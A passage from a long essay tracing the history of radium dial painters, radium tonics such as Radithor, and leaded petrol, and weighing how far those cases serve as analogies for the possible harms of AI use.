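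The decay also produces radon, a radioactive gas. Some of it leaves in the breath, and some collects in the air-filled cavities of the skull. Radium therefore causes two distinctive cancers, one in bone and one in the lining of the sinuses or mastoid (the bone behind the ear). Manufacturers also used a cheaper form, radium-228, which is about two and a half times as effective at causing bone cancer for the same amount of radioactivity. Its radon decays within a minute or so, too quickly to reach the cavities, so researchers attribute the head cancers to radium-226 alone.

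Scientists understood part of the danger by 1920. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes the government laboratory that calibrated most of the radium sold in the United States. Its staff worked with forceps and lead screens, and the head of its radium section had burned his hands. But they guarded against radiation from outside the body. Government doctors who examined the staff in 1922 and 1923 looked for changes in the blood and did not realise that radium would collect in bone.

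### The dial painters

Radium emits alpha particles that make zinc sulphide glow, so a paint containing zinc sulphide and a little radium shines all night without a battery. Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor who had studied with the Curies, developed such a paint in 1913. His company, later the US Radium Corporation, supplied dials to the army and navy in the First World War and then to watchmakers. By 1920 the industry had produced more than a million luminous watches and clocks. The public could also buy a three-dollar kit called Undark to paint things at home.

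US Radium employed up to 250 young women at its plant in Orange, New Jersey, some only fifteen. The numerals on a watch are tiny and the bristles of a brush soon spread, so the women restored the point by drawing the brush between their lips, which their supervisors encouraged. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025) quotes a painter's 1928 interview with a federal investigator. She said the painters had water for rinsing their brushes at first, but someone took it away because it wasted too much paint. Radium then cost about $100,000 a gram. In 1969 a widower recalled that his wife's clothes and the inside of her mouth had glowed.

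The first illnesses were hard to recognise as an industrial disease. Mollie Maggia, a dial painter in Orange, died in 1922, and her death certificate gave syphilis as the cause. Grace Fryer painted dials from 1917 to 1920 and then took another job. Four years later she went to a dentist, Theodor Blum, who found her jaw wasting away and suspected the paint. Five to ten years after starting work, the early patients typically had severe anaemia and jaw infections that would not heal. Others stayed healthy for years after leaving the factory, until a bone broke with little or no force or a tumour appeared.

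### What the company's investigators found

In early 1924 a dental firm warned US Radium that its workers seemed to have phosphorus poisoning. The company hired Cecil Drinker, an industrial hygienist at Harvard, who examined the plant with two colleagues. In June, by the company's own account, Drinker reported that radium looked suspicious and that he could find no other direct cause. The Harvard group did not publish its findings until 1925, after US Radium had asked for a delay because of litigation. Meanwhile, the company told New Jersey's labour department that the study had found the workers in perfect condition.

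US Radium next supported Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University. In 1926 Flinn published his conclusion that the industry had no occupational hazard, although he noted that five Orange painters had died of causes nobody could determine. A year later he described a painter from Connecticut whose thigh bone had broken when she tripped but did not fall, and whose body contained about 100 micrograms of radium. He now thought radium was at least part of the cause, and in 1928 he wrote that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble". Drinker had told the company of the same suspicion in 1924, before Flinn began his study.

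Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, did not work for the company. In 1925 he detected gamma rays from living painters and radon in their breath. Von Sochocky, who had by then left the company, helped with the measurements and turned out to be radioactive too. He died in 1928. In 1929 Martland and a colleague reported two bone sarcomas among fifteen women who had died of radium poisoning. Bone sarcoma is so rare that they ruled out coincidence. By 1931 Martland had counted five sarcomas among eighteen deaths.

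In June 1928 US Radium's president defended the company in a letter to New York City's health commissioner, which Rowland reprints at length. He wrote that the company had kindly hired many people who were unfit for other work, and that the public now blamed radium for whatever was wrong with them. He did not mention Martland. The argument was self-serving but not absurd, since a factory that hires people in poor health will have many sick former employees whatever it makes. Martland could answer it by showing that the sick workers had radium in their bodies, so his case did not depend on how many were sick.

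### The lawsuits

In May 1927 the lawyer Raymond Berry sued US Radium on behalf of Fryer and four other former painters. All five had left the company years earlier, so its president believed the time limit for claims gave him "a perfect defense". New Jersey's compensation law also excluded newly discovered occupational diseases. Both rules suited injuries that appear at once and have a familiar cause.

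Berry needed proof that the women had radium in their bodies. That October, pathologists exhumed the body of Mollie Maggia, sister of two of the plaintiffs, and found 48 micrograms of radium in it. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had once worked for US Radium, then tested the plaintiffs' breath with an electroscope, in which a charged strip of gold leaf falls faster when radiation is present. The leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal for each woman. In court, the company's lawyer had Hughes admit that she was a housewife with small children and that the quantity of radioactivity was minute.

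Flinn and two other experts for the company examined the five women in April 1928 and reported finding no radium. Hughes had the women breathe onto zinc sulphide screens, and an observer with a microscope could see flashes caused by alpha particles in all five cases. In November the company's experts examined the women again with an outside physicist, Gioacchino Failla, who reported that all five were radioactive.

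US Radium asked to postpone the case because its experts would be abroad for the summer, and newspapers accused it of waiting for the women to die. A federal judge, William Clark, negotiated a settlement in June 1928. Each woman received $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical costs, and the company admitted no liability. Coursey notes that Berry later discovered that Clark had a financial interest in the company. When Berry settled another painter's claim in 1930, he had to agree to bring no more cases against US Radium. In Illinois, Catherine Donohue won a judgment against her former employer, the Radium Dial Company, in 1938. She died a few months later, aged 35.

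Federal labour investigators visited 31 plants and found 23 people who had died of radiation poisoning and 19 who were living with it. Of these 42 people, 33 were dial painters, all of whom had pointed their brushes with their lips. In their 1929 report, the investigators suggested that the public did not need luminous dials and that the government should ban them. The government did not, and the industry continued with different working methods.

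### Radium as medicine

Doctors were giving patients radium before most of the dial painters had started work. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the leading American producer, wanted a larger market and in 1913 launched a medical journal called *Radium*. The head of the company's laboratory, Frederick Proescher, injected 34 people and reported that patients tolerated doses of up to 1,000 micrograms well. Rowland estimates from the later follow-up that such an injection gave a woman a 30 to 50% chance of bone or head cancer. The tumour could appear anywhere from five to more than fifty years afterwards, so Proescher could have missed it even if he had observed his patients carefully.

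The American Medical Association accepted the company's radium solutions in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. *Malignancy from Radium* lists syphilis, gout, high blood pressure, epilepsy and multiple sclerosis among the diseases doctors treated with radium. One New York physician claimed to have given 6,000 injections in twelve years.

Maria Rentetzi's *Seduced by Radium* (2022) describes how Standard Chemical turned a scientific curiosity into a household commodity through inventive advertising, attractive packaging and different promises for men and women. In her view, science and commerce were too intertwined to separate. The company's journal, for example, published clinical research on the product the company sold. Because radium was so expensive, many cheaper goods fraudulently sold as "radium" contained none, which protected their buyers from exposure.

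Radithor was bottled water that contained radium, supposedly two micrograms per bottle, and its label certified that it was radioactive. William Bailey, a New Jersey businessman, sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930 for a dollar each. Eben Byers, a wealthy Pittsburgh industrialist and sportsman, began drinking it in 1927 on a doctor's recommendation for an injured arm. He felt so much better that he sent cases to friends. He died in 1932 with a decayed jaw and an abscess in his brain. He is usually estimated to have drunk 1,400 bottles, but measurements of his exhumed body in 1965 suggested that he had drunk more.

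Federal officials had little power over a poisonous medicine if its label was accurate. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act let them take action against medicines whose labels misstated the contents. A 1912 amendment covered false promises of a cure, but only if prosecutors could prove that the seller meant to deceive. Neither law required sellers to show that a medicine was safe, so officials could more easily prosecute the seller of a tonic falsely labelled as containing radium than the seller of one that did contain it. In December 1931 the Federal Trade Commission, which policed advertising, ordered Bailey to stop making his claims, months before Byers died. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

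It would be hard to show that the sellers meant to deceive, because several of them took radium themselves. Researchers who exhumed Bailey found radium in his bones. Findley John, a Midwestern doctor, said at 82 that he had taken about 1,000 micrograms and given his wife 200. Researchers later traced 29 of his patients, some of them because they had symptoms. Five had developed bone cancer and a sixth had cancer of the mastoid.

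### What the follow-up found

From the 1930s onwards, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago searched for people who had taken in radium, using staff lists, city directories and old factory photographs. They also exhumed more than a hundred bodies. Many of the living saw no reason to take part because they felt fine. A former dial painter in Connecticut thought the trip to MIT was too much trouble until a researcher suggested that her husband could go to a ball game.

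By 1990 researchers had measurements for 2,383 people who had been directly exposed to radium. Sixty-four had developed bone sarcomas and 32 had developed cancers of the sinuses or mastoid. Five people had both, so 91 people, or about 4% of the group, had at least one of these cancers. Fewer than three such cancers would be expected over a lifetime in a group of that size without radium exposure.

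The 4% is an unreliable estimate of the risk because researchers often measured people who were already ill. In one analysis of dial painters, Rowland and colleagues counted 42 bone sarcomas among 1,468 women. When they counted only women who had lived at least two years after their first measurement, they found 13 among 1,257. Some of the most heavily exposed painters had also died before anyone could measure them, which biased the estimate in the other direction.

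The relation to dose is much clearer. Researchers ranked all 2,383 people by the radium that had entered their blood, giving extra weight to radium-228. None of the 2,101 people with the lowest doses had a bone sarcoma, and the lowest dose at which one occurred was equivalent to 100 micrograms of radium-226. For head cancers the lowest reliable figure was 78 micrograms. To estimate how much paint the women swallowed, Flinn had collected the cloths on which painters at another factory wiped their brushes. His result implies that a painter could have absorbed 100 micrograms in six weeks to eight months of work, depending on how much radium the paint contained.

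Rowland found that the risk of bone sarcoma rose roughly with the cube of the dose, so half the dose carried about a ninth of the risk. A model with no risk below 79 micrograms fitted the data equally well. *Sarcoma risk after radiation exposure* still lists the effect of low doses as an open question.

Bone sarcomas appeared between 5 and 63 years after first exposure to radium, and head cancers between 19 and 59 years. One woman started work at Radium Dial in Ottawa, Illinois, in 1923, at fifteen, and left four years later. Doctors diagnosed her with a bone sarcoma in 1967 and a cancer of the middle ear and mastoid in 1973.

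Most dial workers developed neither cancer. Among 1,301 women who had entered the industry before 1930, 85 died of the two cancers. Another 724 died of other causes, slightly fewer than the 755 expected from the death rates of the time. Rowland found it remarkable that so few people had suffered significant damage, and thought this was perhaps the most important finding.

Among 1,261 dial painters, 26 had died of breast cancer, when the researchers expected 16. But deaths did not rise with the estimated radiation dose from the workplace, and in one factory town they were far below normal. Rowland concluded that breast cancer was more common among women exposed to radium, but that nobody knew why.

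### After the painters stopped using their lips

Factories largely ended lip-pointing in 1925 and 1926, once newspapers had reported the deaths. The measurements of women in the industry show the result.

| First hired | Women measured | Average radium-226 absorbed (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1919 | 215 | 79 |
| 1920–1924 | 331 | 73 |
| 1925–1929 | 267 | 9.8 |
| 1930–1934 | 43 | 1.2 |
| 1935–1939 | 54 | 1.3 |
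| 1940–1944 | 446 | 1.0 |

Rowland knew of no bone or head cancer from radium in anyone who entered the industry after 1925. Many new workers joined during the Second World War to paint aircraft instruments, but they absorbed no more radium than those hired in the 1930s. Among 1,242 women first employed between 1930 and 1949, researchers counted 350 deaths by the end of 1989, compared with an expected 343.

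The history of radium therefore supports the case for responsible adoption as well as the case against it. Factories went on using radium for decades, but the cancers it was known to cause disappeared among new workers once managers understood how it was getting into the body and prevented it. The rule that worked was almost exactly what Glyph wanted, which was to keep radium paint out of his mouth.

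The change came too late for women who already had radium in their bones, and it did not end exposure. Government physicists who tested workers in 1929 and 1930 found up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in people hired after 1926. Some analyses found more breast cancer than expected among women hired in the 1930s and 1940s, although they had absorbed little radium. The US Department of Energy ended the research in 1993, while more than a thousand of the people measured were still alive. Martinez and colleagues are now recalculating the doses of 3,276 dial workers, nearly all of whom have since died, to estimate their risks over whole lifetimes.

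A formal limit followed in 1941, when the navy needed luminous instruments and wanted safety rules for the factories. The committee that wrote the rules included Martland and Flinn. It had reliable measurements for 27 people, most of whom had carried radium for many years. Seven had 0.5 micrograms or less left in their bodies and no symptoms. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 micrograms, and all were ill.

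The committee set the limit at 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. According to Coursey, the nine men chose a level they would have accepted for their own wives and daughters, but left this reasoning out of the published rules. The limit was stricter than it looks, because new workers were never to exceed it, while the people in the study had once carried far more radium than the committee's figures show. By the Elgin formula, someone who had absorbed 100 micrograms would have only about half a microgram left after twenty years. The limit later served as a starting point for the rules on plutonium.

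### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Computational Quackery*, an essay by the blogger arendt, compares companies that adopt language models everywhere with the people who drank Radithor. Its history is mostly sound. It follows Rentetzi in treating radium medicine as a mainstream business whose marketing claimed more than the science supported, and it acknowledges that radiation and language models both have good uses. It leaves out the dial painters, whose history is evidence that people can make a dangerous material much safer to work with.

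The essay's claims about AI need evidence of their own. arendt cites reports of "workslop", poor AI output that wastes colleagues' time, and of "knowledge decay", in which an organisation loses skills and reliable information. The essay connects these to radium only by metaphor, through words that journalists use for them, such as "decay" and "crumble". Radium atoms decay at a fixed rate that physicists can measure, whereas a company's knowledge decays when people forget things or copy them wrongly.

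Most of these harms also become visible quickly. In one example arendt takes from the *Harvard Business Review*, insurers send a healthcare provider long documents written with AI, and the provider has another AI review them because human reviewers cost too much. Errors may well accumulate, but someone can check a sample against the original files today. The essay reports that companies started to cut back on AI when suppliers began to charge by use, which suggests that they can change how they use AI when they notice a cost. It also warns of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate because developers train them on other models' output. That would make the product worse rather than injure its users, and so far the models have kept improving.

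The closest parallel to radium in the essay is deskilling, which arendt expects to do long-term harm that people will be too deskilled to notice. Radium shows that a product can do harm its users cannot feel, but only studies of AI users can show whether AI does the same.

Some lessons from radium apply to AI. Proescher's patients tolerated their injections for as long as he watched them, and an AI trial lasting a few weeks would likewise miss harm that takes years to appear. Byers's enthusiasm and John's long life were poor evidence of safety, as is AI developers' all-day use of their own products. US Radium had Drinker's warning about a year before the public did. AI companies also hold information the public lacks, in conversation records that could show how heavy users fare over time, though this does not mean they are hiding injuries. Martland could settle whether radium was harmful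 because he did not need the company's permission to take his own measurements, whereas researchers outside the AI companies often do.

Harm from AI will be harder to study than harm from radium. Investigators can measure radium in a person's body decades after exposure, even after death, but a conversation with a chatbot leaves no such residue. Developers also replace AI models every few months, whereas radium-226 has not changed since 1917, so a study that followed users for twenty years would mostly describe products that no longer existed.

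Radium also caused cancers so rare that two cases among fifteen deaths were enough to raise the alarm. The harms people suspect AI of causing, such as weaker judgement, lost skills or worse mental health, are common and have many other causes. They are more like the painters' breast cancer than their bone cancer. Researchers could not explain the breast cancer even with decades of records and individually measured doses. If AI causes these harms, individual cases will not reveal them, and detecting them will require large comparisons of users and non-users.

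Dial factories could also remove the danger and keep the benefit, because workers could paint watches without swallowing radium. Radithor was sold as a radium drink, so its customers could not use it without swallowing radium. AI may have uses of both kinds. A programmer can accept code from a model and still check it line by line. But a student who has a chatbot write an essay to avoid the work of writing gets no practice, and no safety rule can provide that practice without requiring the work.

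## Leaded petrol: a useful additive, a known poison and a dispute over who must prove harm

Petrol with a little lead added went on sale in the United States in February 1923, and by the 1970s almost every country sold it. The lead made engines run better but left the exhaust as fine dust, so even people who had never owned a car absorbed it. Dial factories had removed most of the danger of radium by stopping workers from pointing brushes with their lips, but exposure to lead from petrol did not depend on any such habit. In most people, the harm was too slight for them or their doctors to notice.

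### Engine knock and its remedies

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. The flame should spread smoothly across the cylinder, but it heats and compresses the mixture ahead of it, and if that mixture gets hot enough it ignites by itself, all at once. The jump in pressure makes a metallic knock, wastes power and can damage the piston. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each litre of fuel but also makes the mixture hotter, so knock limited how powerful and economical an engine could be.

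Tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, raised that limit. It breaks up in the heat of the cylinder and forms tiny particles of lead oxide. Fuel about to ignite by itself contains many short-lived reactive fragments, each of which helps to make more. The particles remove these fragments and slow the chain reaction until the flame arrives. Lead oxide also fouls valves and spark plugs, so manufacturers added bromine and chlorine compounds that turned it into a vapour, which the exhaust carried out of the engine and into the street.

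Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. According to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), it took two to four grams per gallon, which cost about a penny. The team already knew of other remedies. Ethyl alcohol worked equally well if it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel. Benzene also worked, and refiners were learning to make petrol that knocked less. In 1922 Midgley wrote that engineers had known about alcohol and benzene "for some time", but in 1925 he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available.

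General Motors preferred lead largely for the money. In 1923 Midgley calculated that it could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. *Timeline*, a chronology of the fuels, records that Midgley had patented one blend of alcohol and petrol in 1920, but that patent would not have stopped rivals from selling other blends. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, therefore simplifies slightly when it says General Motors chose lead because nobody could patent ethanol.

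Alcohol cost more than lead, but not so much more that it was an unrealistic substitute. The Ford Motor Company, a competitor with its own interests, reported in 1925 that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost between one and four cents, and it would have replaced some of the petrol.

### The deaths of 1924

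The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* recounts from government archives how the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead oxide dust would probably linger in busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, the head of the service, asked the manufacturers about the risk, Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

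General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which made and sold the additive, gained the right to approve them. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

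Before the Bureau had reported, workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Within a week, at the end of October 1924, five of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead unit had died and 35 were seriously ill. Reporters then discovered earlier deaths at two other plants. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. The *New York Times* counted more than 300 cases of poisoning there in two years. Historians' counts of the deaths at all three plants range from 13 to about 19.

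Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of journalists and said he was taking no risk at all, although he had gone to Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

Officials reacted to these quick, conspicuous injuries as they would to an air crash. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales, and the companies made their factories safer. But injuries from concentrated vapour in a factory could not show what traces of lead in the street would do to a child over ten years. On that question, the Bureau of Mines announced the day after the fifth man died that the public was in no danger. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let dust build up.

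An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* reported evidence of "complete safety". Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was a respected health official in Ohio, but readers did not know that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Rosner (2026) recalls that the editors apologised sixty years later, after he and Markowitz exposed this in 1985.

### Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, scientists and trade unionists together in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, argued more effectively that nobody should give up so valuable a material on the basis of opinion. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the company would stop selling leaded petrol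 "from that moment".

The historian Alan Loeb named this the Kehoe rule, under which use continues until somebody shows harm. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, complained in a letter that the authorities had never prohibited anything "until it was proved to have killed a number of people". He hoped that in future a substance like tetraethyl lead would stay out of general use until its makers had proved it harmless. In a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had also predicted that poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

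Hamilton doubted that any precautions would work outside a factory. "How are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. But most of the health officials sided with Kehoe. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city death statistics gave no reason for a ban. Hayhurst argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for some poisonings to come to light. In private he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that progress could not continue if it had to be kept out.

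Kehoe's rule meant that Ethyl could hardly lose, although it sounds fair and is how most goods reach the shops. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) uses Loeb's work to explain why. Ethyl would keep its profits if lead in petrol was harmless, and even if it was harmful, Ethyl would keep them for the decades that proof would take, while the public bore the injuries. The promise to stop could protect people only if somebody independent was looking for harm and both sides had agreed what would count as finding it, and Kehoe offered neither of these.

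No study can fully satisfy Henderson's rule, or any other open-ended demand for proof of safety, so a regulator who took the rule literally could keep almost anything off the market. How much caution is reasonable depends partly on what people would have to give up, and they would have given up little by going without leaded petrol. Other anti-knock additives existed, and the conference had planned to hear from their inventors, but it decided that these additives were outside its scope and ended after one day.

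### A short study and a long silence

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio. Some drove cars or worked in garages that used leaded petrol, others did the same jobs with unleaded fuel, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. It found small amounts of stored lead and some damaged blood cells but no clear cases of poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

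The study included no children, and nobody had used leaded petrol for much more than two years. To estimate how much lead would reach the street, one committee member relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that lead could have accumulated like that only at first, because an engine that kept storing it would eventually have filled up.

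The committee knew its evidence was limited. It warned that wider and longer use might bring chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and it urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Its recommendations were close to responsible adoption. Ethyl adopted the safety rules for workers. The Public Health Service did not continue the research. Kehoe, who had advised that industry should pay for it, did the work himself.

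He did it for about forty years, as medical director of Ethyl and head of a laboratory in Cincinnati that the lead industry had built and largely funded. He taught that lead in the body is natural, that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it takes it in, that it does no harm below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood.

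Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body, but the people he used for comparison had also been exposed to lead. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that he first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same factory, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the whole factory was contaminated, he went to a village in Mexico and found lead in the people there, and also in the dishes they ate from.

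The first scientist to challenge him effectively was Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, which let him measure the much smaller amounts in old Greenland ice, tuna from the deep Pacific and mummies from before the Iron Age. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

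Patterson also objected to the word "normal". Doctors called a blood lead level normal if it was close to the average, and then assumed that it was harmless. He wanted them to call it "typical", and to keep "natural" for the level before people polluted the world. The term "normal technology" can cause the same confusion. If most people use a product, it is typical, but that is no evidence of how it affects them.

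Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal, thought it was wrong, and recommended publishing it so that everyone could see its errors. The following year he told a Senate committee that there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. When a senator asked whether other doctors were equally certain, he answered that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. He probably did, because hardly anyone else had been able to get funding to study it. Patterson testified a week later. By his own account, Ethyl had offered him research money for results that would help its cause, and he lost two large research contracts after refusing.

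### Children's teeth and the end of leaded petrol

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but not what the lead did to them. Doctors could recognise lead poisoning in children who had eaten flakes of old paint and arrived in hospital with fits. They had no good way to study children who seemed well, because a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected the milk teeth of some 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth store lead as they grow. In the main comparison, published in 1979, 58 children with high lead levels scored about four IQ points lower than 100 with low levels. Teachers also described the children with high levels as distractible more often.

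Poverty might have explained the link between lead and test scores, since it affects scores and poorer families tended to live near busy roads and in flats with old paint. Needleman adjusted for social class and other differences, but scientists working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating the data. Official inquiries cleared him, and other researchers repeated the finding. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled the records of 1,333 children from seven studies. As blood lead rose from about 2 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about four points. From 10 to 20, it fell by only about two more. The first few micrograms therefore did the most damage, whereas radium caused almost no bone cancers at low doses.

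The US government had begun to remove lead before most of this evidence existed. Congress passed strict limits on exhaust gases in 1970, and car makers planned to meet them with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars would need unleaded petrol regardless of health concerns. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted to reduce lead in the fuel for older cars, to protect health. In Bridbord and Hanson (2009), *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, two former EPA employees describe how they got the job in their first full-time posts, mainly because nobody else was free.

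The EPA first relied on an equation that predicted the lead in people's blood from the lead in the air. Critics showed that the equation was weak because it ignored other sources of lead. The agency then asked scientists for more evidence and based its case on dust and soil near roads, which small children get on their hands and swallow. The final rule came out in December 1973. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The EPA had to give good evidence of danger but did not have to wait for certainty, so the court adopted neither Kehoe's rule nor Henderson's.

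The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from 1986 refiners could add no more than 0.1 grams to a gallon of leaded fuel. The average blood lead of young American children fell from about 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans, but blood lead fell in step with petrol lead, and it did in other countries too.

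Once most children had less lead in their blood, researchers could see effects they had missed. In the 1970s almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre, so nobody could compare children above that level with children below it. Bridbord and Hanson conclude that scientists could not have identified the harm from low levels of lead until the phase-out had begun. Under Kehoe's rule, sales would have continued until someone produced evidence of that harm.

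Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in many places. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists heart disease, stroke and kidney disease among lead's effects on adults, and concludes that no level of lead is safe. A 1985 EPA study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

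### How many IQ points?

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. The average loss was about six points for people born in the late 1960s. The researchers took children's blood lead levels from national health surveys, which began measuring them in 1976. They inferred the levels for older generations from how much leaded petrol the country had burned each year. They then applied the relation between blood lead and IQ found in studies of children.

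The total is uncertain at each of these steps. Nobody tested the blood of most people born before the 1970s, and the link between lead and IQ comes from observational studies, so it may partly reflect the effects of poverty. The estimate also counts lead from paint and pipes. The researchers printed the total as 824,097,690, which is far more precise than their method allows. Still, a loss of a few IQ points per person is well supported.

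Losing three IQ points would make little difference to most people, and many would score three points higher or lower if they retook the test a week later. But a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people have very high or very low scores. Psychologists scale IQ scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and everyone in a population of a million loses three points.

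| IQ score | People, average 100 | People, average 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 22,750 | 35,930 |
| Above 130 | 22,750 | 13,900 |

An IQ below 70 is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability. The number of people below that score rises by about 13,000, or 58%, while the number above 130 falls by 39%.

In this simplified case, the extra 13,000 are the people who now score between 67 and 70. In reality, lead lowers some children's scores more than others', and nobody knows what a particular child would have scored without it. A doctor who examined all 35,930 people could not tell which of them would have scored above 70 without lead. None of them could easily prove in court that lead was responsible, whereas the dial painters could use Elizabeth Hughes's measurements of the radium in their breath to prove that radium had harmed them.

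Researchers need an accurate test and about 390 people in each of two groups, one exposed and one not, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between them. The 1925 committee examined 252 men in five groups for signs of poisoning.

### "LLMs are Lead"

The writer Quinn Norton compares chatbots to lead in emptywheel's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part Four)*, an essay subtitled "LLMs are Lead" on an American political blog. Most of the essay's discussion of lead concerns the Romans, who sweetened wine with it and ran water through it, although some of them knew it was poisonous. Norton notes that lead is still indispensable, for example as a shield against radiation, and advises people to use it at a safe distance and keep it away from children. Norton criticises chatbots that companies design to be agreeable and to keep people talking. Emptywheel's *What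 We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part Three)* had exempted specialised systems that predict protein shapes or count fish.

A reader brought up leaded petrol in the comments on Norton's essay, which does not mention it. Petrol is the more useful comparison because it did slight harm to nearly everybody, whereas Norton is mainly concerned with severe harm to a vulnerable minority, such as people in a crisis or with a mental illness. Norton suspects that chatbots also do slight, widespread harm, and writes that people who let one think for them "can just become less, reduced over time", but offers no study to support this. Norton also says children's use of chatbots for homework probably doesn't matter much. If the comparison with petrol holds, that use should be among the first things to worry about, since it involves millions of children every week while they are still learning.

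If AI does a small amount of harm to each person, the total could still be large. The arithmetic in the table works for any ability that follows a bell curve. If chatbots lowered the average reader's comprehension by a fifth of a standard deviation, the number of very poor readers would rise by more than half, and if they raised it by the same amount, that number would fall by about 40%. The calculation shows how a small average effect can become a large social one, but only experiments on thinking and skill can show whether there is an effect and in which direction.

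Leaded petrol and AI both affect people who do not use them, but in different ways. Nriagu contrasts leaded petrol with cigarettes, which mainly endanger the people who choose to smoke them. A child beside a main road took in lead just as the driver did. Norton, replying to a reader who wanted to block AI everywhere, called it "kind of an environmental toxin" because nobody can escape its effects on other people. That is a reasonable description of AI's social effects. But if chatbots weaken their users' judgement, non-users are harmed by the users' mistakes rather than by a milder form of the same injury. Those mistakes are often easier to trace than lead in the blood.

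Non-users are also valuable to researchers. By the 1970s, no American children were free of lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. In August 2026, about four in ten working-age Americans still did not use generative AI. They differ from users in age, work and education, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But researchers can recruit people with little experience of chatbots and randomly assign some of them to use one. That will become harder as schools and employers make AI part of ordinary work.

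A reader called Chris Perkins thought the comparison with lead might be apt but was premature, and worried more about the few companies that own the largest models. Ethyl had power over the evidence because it paid for nearly all the research and, in the case of the Bureau of Mines, had a contractual right to approve what the government published. AI companies have no such monopoly, because any university can buy access to a chatbot and test it on volunteers. But the companies do control their users' conversation records. Ethyl's contracts suggest checking whether a company can approve or delay the results of studies that depend on those records, and Hayhurst's editorial suggests checking whether the experts who vouch for a product are paid by its maker.

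### A known poison and a suspected one

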